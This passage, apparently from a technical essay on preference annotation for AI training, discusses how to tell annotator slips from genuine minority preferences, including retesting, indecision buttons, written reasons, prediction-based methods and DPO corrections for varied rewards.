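The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their lean, which fails if people remember their first answer. If half of the second answers in the noise world were copied from memory, self-disagreement would fall from 35.4% to 17.7%. The developer would then mistake repeated errors for differences in preference and calculate a τ of 0.35, although everyone has the same preference.

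A longer delay between rounds makes annotators less likely to remember their first answers but gives them more time to change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examines how people's competence at recognising social influence develops, partly by comparing each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after a project. If practice corrects someone's misunderstanding, their answers will differ between the two rounds, and the calculation will treat the change as random variation even though the original error wasn't a slip.

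In *Consistency is Key*, which *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) study label variation by retesting annotators. They use intra-annotator agreement, which is how much annotators agree with themselves.

Consistency varies a great deal between tasks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same word sequences recurred weeks or months later, the expert made the same decision 99.3% of the time for parts of speech and 100% of the time for which word depends on which. The paper describes these figures as an upper bound, because consistency is easiest on repeated phrases, and warns that a second annotator might not have made the same decisions.

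By contrast, the ten people in the three-day preference retest described earlier favoured the same response only 68% of the time. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they are a good reason not to apply a slip rate from a task with right answers to preferences.

Swapping the positions of the two responses when a pair is repeated is an easy precaution. An annotator who always clicks left will then contradict themselves on every repeated pair instead of appearing perfectly consistent.

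### People who are torn

Annotators can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities and can't always trade them off. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately, weighting each priority by its importance. The person is indifferent if both totals are low and conflicted if both are high and similar.

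Suppose an annotator's concern for sympathy gives P a score of 0.5, and their concern for the speaker's time gives Q a score of 0.4. The total is 0.9 and the difference is 0.1. If the annotator needs a difference of at least a quarter of the total to decide, they are in conflict. With scores of 0.05 and 0.04, they would be close to indifferent. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores, so it treats both cases as a weak preference for P.

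If the torn annotator has to choose, they may pick P today and Q next week, and withdraw neither label when they check them. As noted earlier, τ is zero if everyone is torn in the same way, so under the rule, the developer should clean up the labels. An "I can't decide" button would lead the developer to ask further questions instead.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier study about allocating kidneys. One participant had to choose between a recipient who had a dependent and would live ten more years and one who had no dependents and would live twenty. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two of their three comparisons. These signs included hedging and self-correction, which are also common when people think aloud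 before reaching a firm view, so the counts probably overstate how many participants were torn.

A person may also care about the pattern of decisions instead of each decision. Suppose an annotator wants a chatbot's stories to feature male and female doctors equally often. Shown the same pair of stories twice, they might choose the one with a woman the first time and the one with a man the second. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected in ordinary pairwise comparisons, so their weight can't be learned from that data alone.

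One simulation tested what happens when undecided people are forced to choose. Each simulated person had weights on five features, and a learner tried to infer those weights from the person's comparisons. When undecided people tossed a coin, favoured options similar to themselves, or followed only the most important priority that could decide between the options, the error in the inferred weights reached 14–24% of the maximum. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the available benefit, but the worst single decision lost between 17% and 39%.

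Letting the simulated people report indecision reduced error considerably. In one setting, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Discarding undecided answers can therefore be worse than forcing a choice. Separate buttons for indifference and conflict hardly improved learning speed, so one button may be enough if the developer only cares about speed.

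These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from random noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding, and paid annotators have an incentive to do so.

### Written reasons

An annotator who misunderstands a question can give the same mistaken answer every time it is repeated, but asking for an explanation may reveal the misunderstanding. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested this on a different task. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. They later judged which of the labels and reasons were valid.

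*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, emphasises two strengths of this design. Annotators wrote their reasons when they chose the labels, so the reasons were less likely to be justifications invented afterwards. The check took place two months later, blind and with everyone's labels and reasons pooled, which should make people less inclined to defend a label just because it was theirs.

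Annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for the 500 items. Items averaged 1.50 different labels when the researchers kept only labels that passed self-validation, in which annotators judged their own labels and reasons, and 1.28 when they kept only labels that passed validation by the other annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that legitimate variation often conceals errors, but that some variation remains after the errors are removed. They selected items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the results can't be used to estimate how common errors are in ordinary data.

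The totals imply that at least 107 labels passed self-validation but failed peer judgement. Peer judgement is a reasonable test of whether one sentence follows from another, because annotators can miss a flaw in their own logic. But for a choice between P and Q, peer judgement would again let the majority overrule the minority. Self-validation fits the definition of error used here much more closely, because it tests whether annotators withdraw their own labels when they recheck them.

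Written reasons help most when the developer can check them against a specific guideline. Suppose an annotator chooses reply Q because "it gets to the point faster, as the question asks". If the guideline requires sympathy, the developer can show it to the annotator, who will probably withdraw the label. An annotator who writes "I find gushing replies patronising" is expressing a preference, so there is no mistake to correct. If the guideline only requires replies to be "helpful", the developer can learn from the reason how the annotator understood that word, but has no basis for calling that reading wrong.

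The main drawback is cost, because having four people check 1,933 explanations takes 7,732 judgements on top of the original labelling and explanation writing. Most developers could afford this only for a sample.

Some useful evidence takes almost no effort to keep. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) urges researchers to release individual labels, even for a small part of a dataset, along with details such as annotator IDs and completion times. If an annotator chose between two long replies in three seconds, the choice was probably careless. But completion times can't be used to identify someone who read both replies slowly and misunderstood the question.

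### Predicting other people's answers

Developers can also ask annotators to predict what other people will choose. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, used such predictions in his "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a reply that recommends antibiotics for a cold, and 40% prefer one that correctly advises against them. The misinformed annotators expect 80% of people to prefer the antibiotics reply. The better-informed ones know that the misconception is common and expect 70%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76%, but only 60% prefer that reply. The reply advising against antibiotics is therefore surprisingly popular, and the method selects it even though most annotators preferred the other one.

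The method works because people who don't know the answer must allow for both possible answers when they predict the vote, whereas the actual vote reflects the facts. It needs a question with a correct answer, honest predictions and a crowd whose knowledge depends on which answer is true. If a persuasive falsehood fools everyone, nobody can predict the mistake. When the conditions hold, the method can identify a correct minority that majority voting and Dawid-Skene estimation would both treat as wrong.

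Asking annotators to predict each other's choices can't settle a question of taste. Suppose 23% of annotators choose Q and the rest choose P. Those who choose Q expect 40% of others to choose it, while those who choose P expect only 10%, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their tastes. The average prediction for Q is 17%, which is below its actual share, so Q is "surprisingly popular". That shows only that annotators underestimated the minority's size. Someone who concluded that Q is the correct answer would be mistaking one group's preference for a fact, as would someone who used a noise model to conclude that P is correct.

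The predictions may still be useful alongside a repeat. The next table suggests how to interpret a label for Q on this pair.

| Choice when asked again | What the annotator expects most people to choose | Most plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | A slip |
| Q | P | Dissent, by someone who knows they are in the minority |
| Q | Q | A misreading, or dissent by someone who thinks others agree |

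An annotator who thinks the question is about brevity will expect other people to choose the brief reply too. A dissenter who expects to be in the minority has at least noticed why most people would prefer P. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who know their opinion is unusual can also be wrong about the facts.

### Training on two labels from the same person

Developers don't have to sort every label into error or minority preference before training. Shirali and colleagues use links between labels to move DPO closer to the average reward across users.

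If people have different reward gaps, the share who choose P is not σ(average gap). The correction adds another term from the Taylor expansion:

share for P ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. When the average gap favours P, σ″ is negative, so more variation between people lowers the predicted share. Plain DPO leaves out the second term and shrinks the gap instead.

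To estimate the variance from two labels per person, Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices, then apply it with the same comparison entered twice. This gives the variance in people's probabilities of choosing P (which equals τ/4), and dividing it by σ′(average gap)² gives an approximate variance of the reward gap. The two labels can come from different comparisons, which avoids remembered answers, but the model must then generalise well enough to predict how a person would label the same comparison twice.

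In a small simulation with three groups of equal size, plain DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. A stronger correction than the one derived from theory worked even better.

The approximation is much less accurate in the split world, where the average gap is 1.77 and its variance is 5.5. The formula predicts that P will get 85% of the labels without the correction and 61% with it. The true share is 77%, so the correction overshoots and makes the prediction less accurate. The correction works better for a population whose reward gaps are spread fairly evenly around the average than for one with a large majority and a strongly opposed minority.

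### When every group labels every pair

Shirali and colleagues give a loss function that recovers the average reward exactly, given unlimited data, if the developer knows the groups and can get a label from each group on every pair. This assumes that the groups are equally large and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model. The loss ignores every pair on which the groups disagree.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group's odds of choosing P over Q are e^gap, where the gap is the group's score for P minus its score for Q. The odds that all the groups choose P rather than all choosing Q are the product of their individual odds, or e^(sum of gaps). With n groups, the sum is n times the average gap, so the loss for a unanimous choice of P is −log σ(n × average gap).

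Suppose four groups prefer P and one prefers Q, and each chooses its favourite 95% of the time. All five choose P 4.1% of the time and Q about 0.0006% of the time. The ratio is roughly 6,900 to 1, which gives an average gap of 1.77, the correct value for the split world. But by keeping only the unanimous cases, the developer discards nearly 96% of the data.

Almost all of the remaining data are cases where the fifth group chose P against its own preference. The loss estimates how strongly that group feels from how rarely this happens. In the Bradley-Terry model, such choices become rarer as the preference gets stronger, but in the split world they are slips, which occur 5% of the time however much people care. A more careless minority would therefore appear to have weaker preferences, so error must be measured even when everyone's group is known.

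Shirali and colleagues tested the loss on their relabelled version of HH-RLHF, which has three artificial groups. The language model's implied ranking agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for plain DPO. To create the training data, they redrew the three groups' choices on each pair until all three agreed. The comparison therefore didn't account for the annotations that a developer with real annotators would lose by discarding disagreements.

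They also prove that losses of this kind cannot avoid this waste. With more than three groups, a loss must ignore every disagreement if it recovers the average reward and depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to them.

Their practical alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group, average the scores, use the averages to relabel the pairs, and then run DPO. This uses the disagreements but requires training and storing several models. It also requires enough labels from the smallest group to keep that group's labelling mistakes from distorting its reward model.
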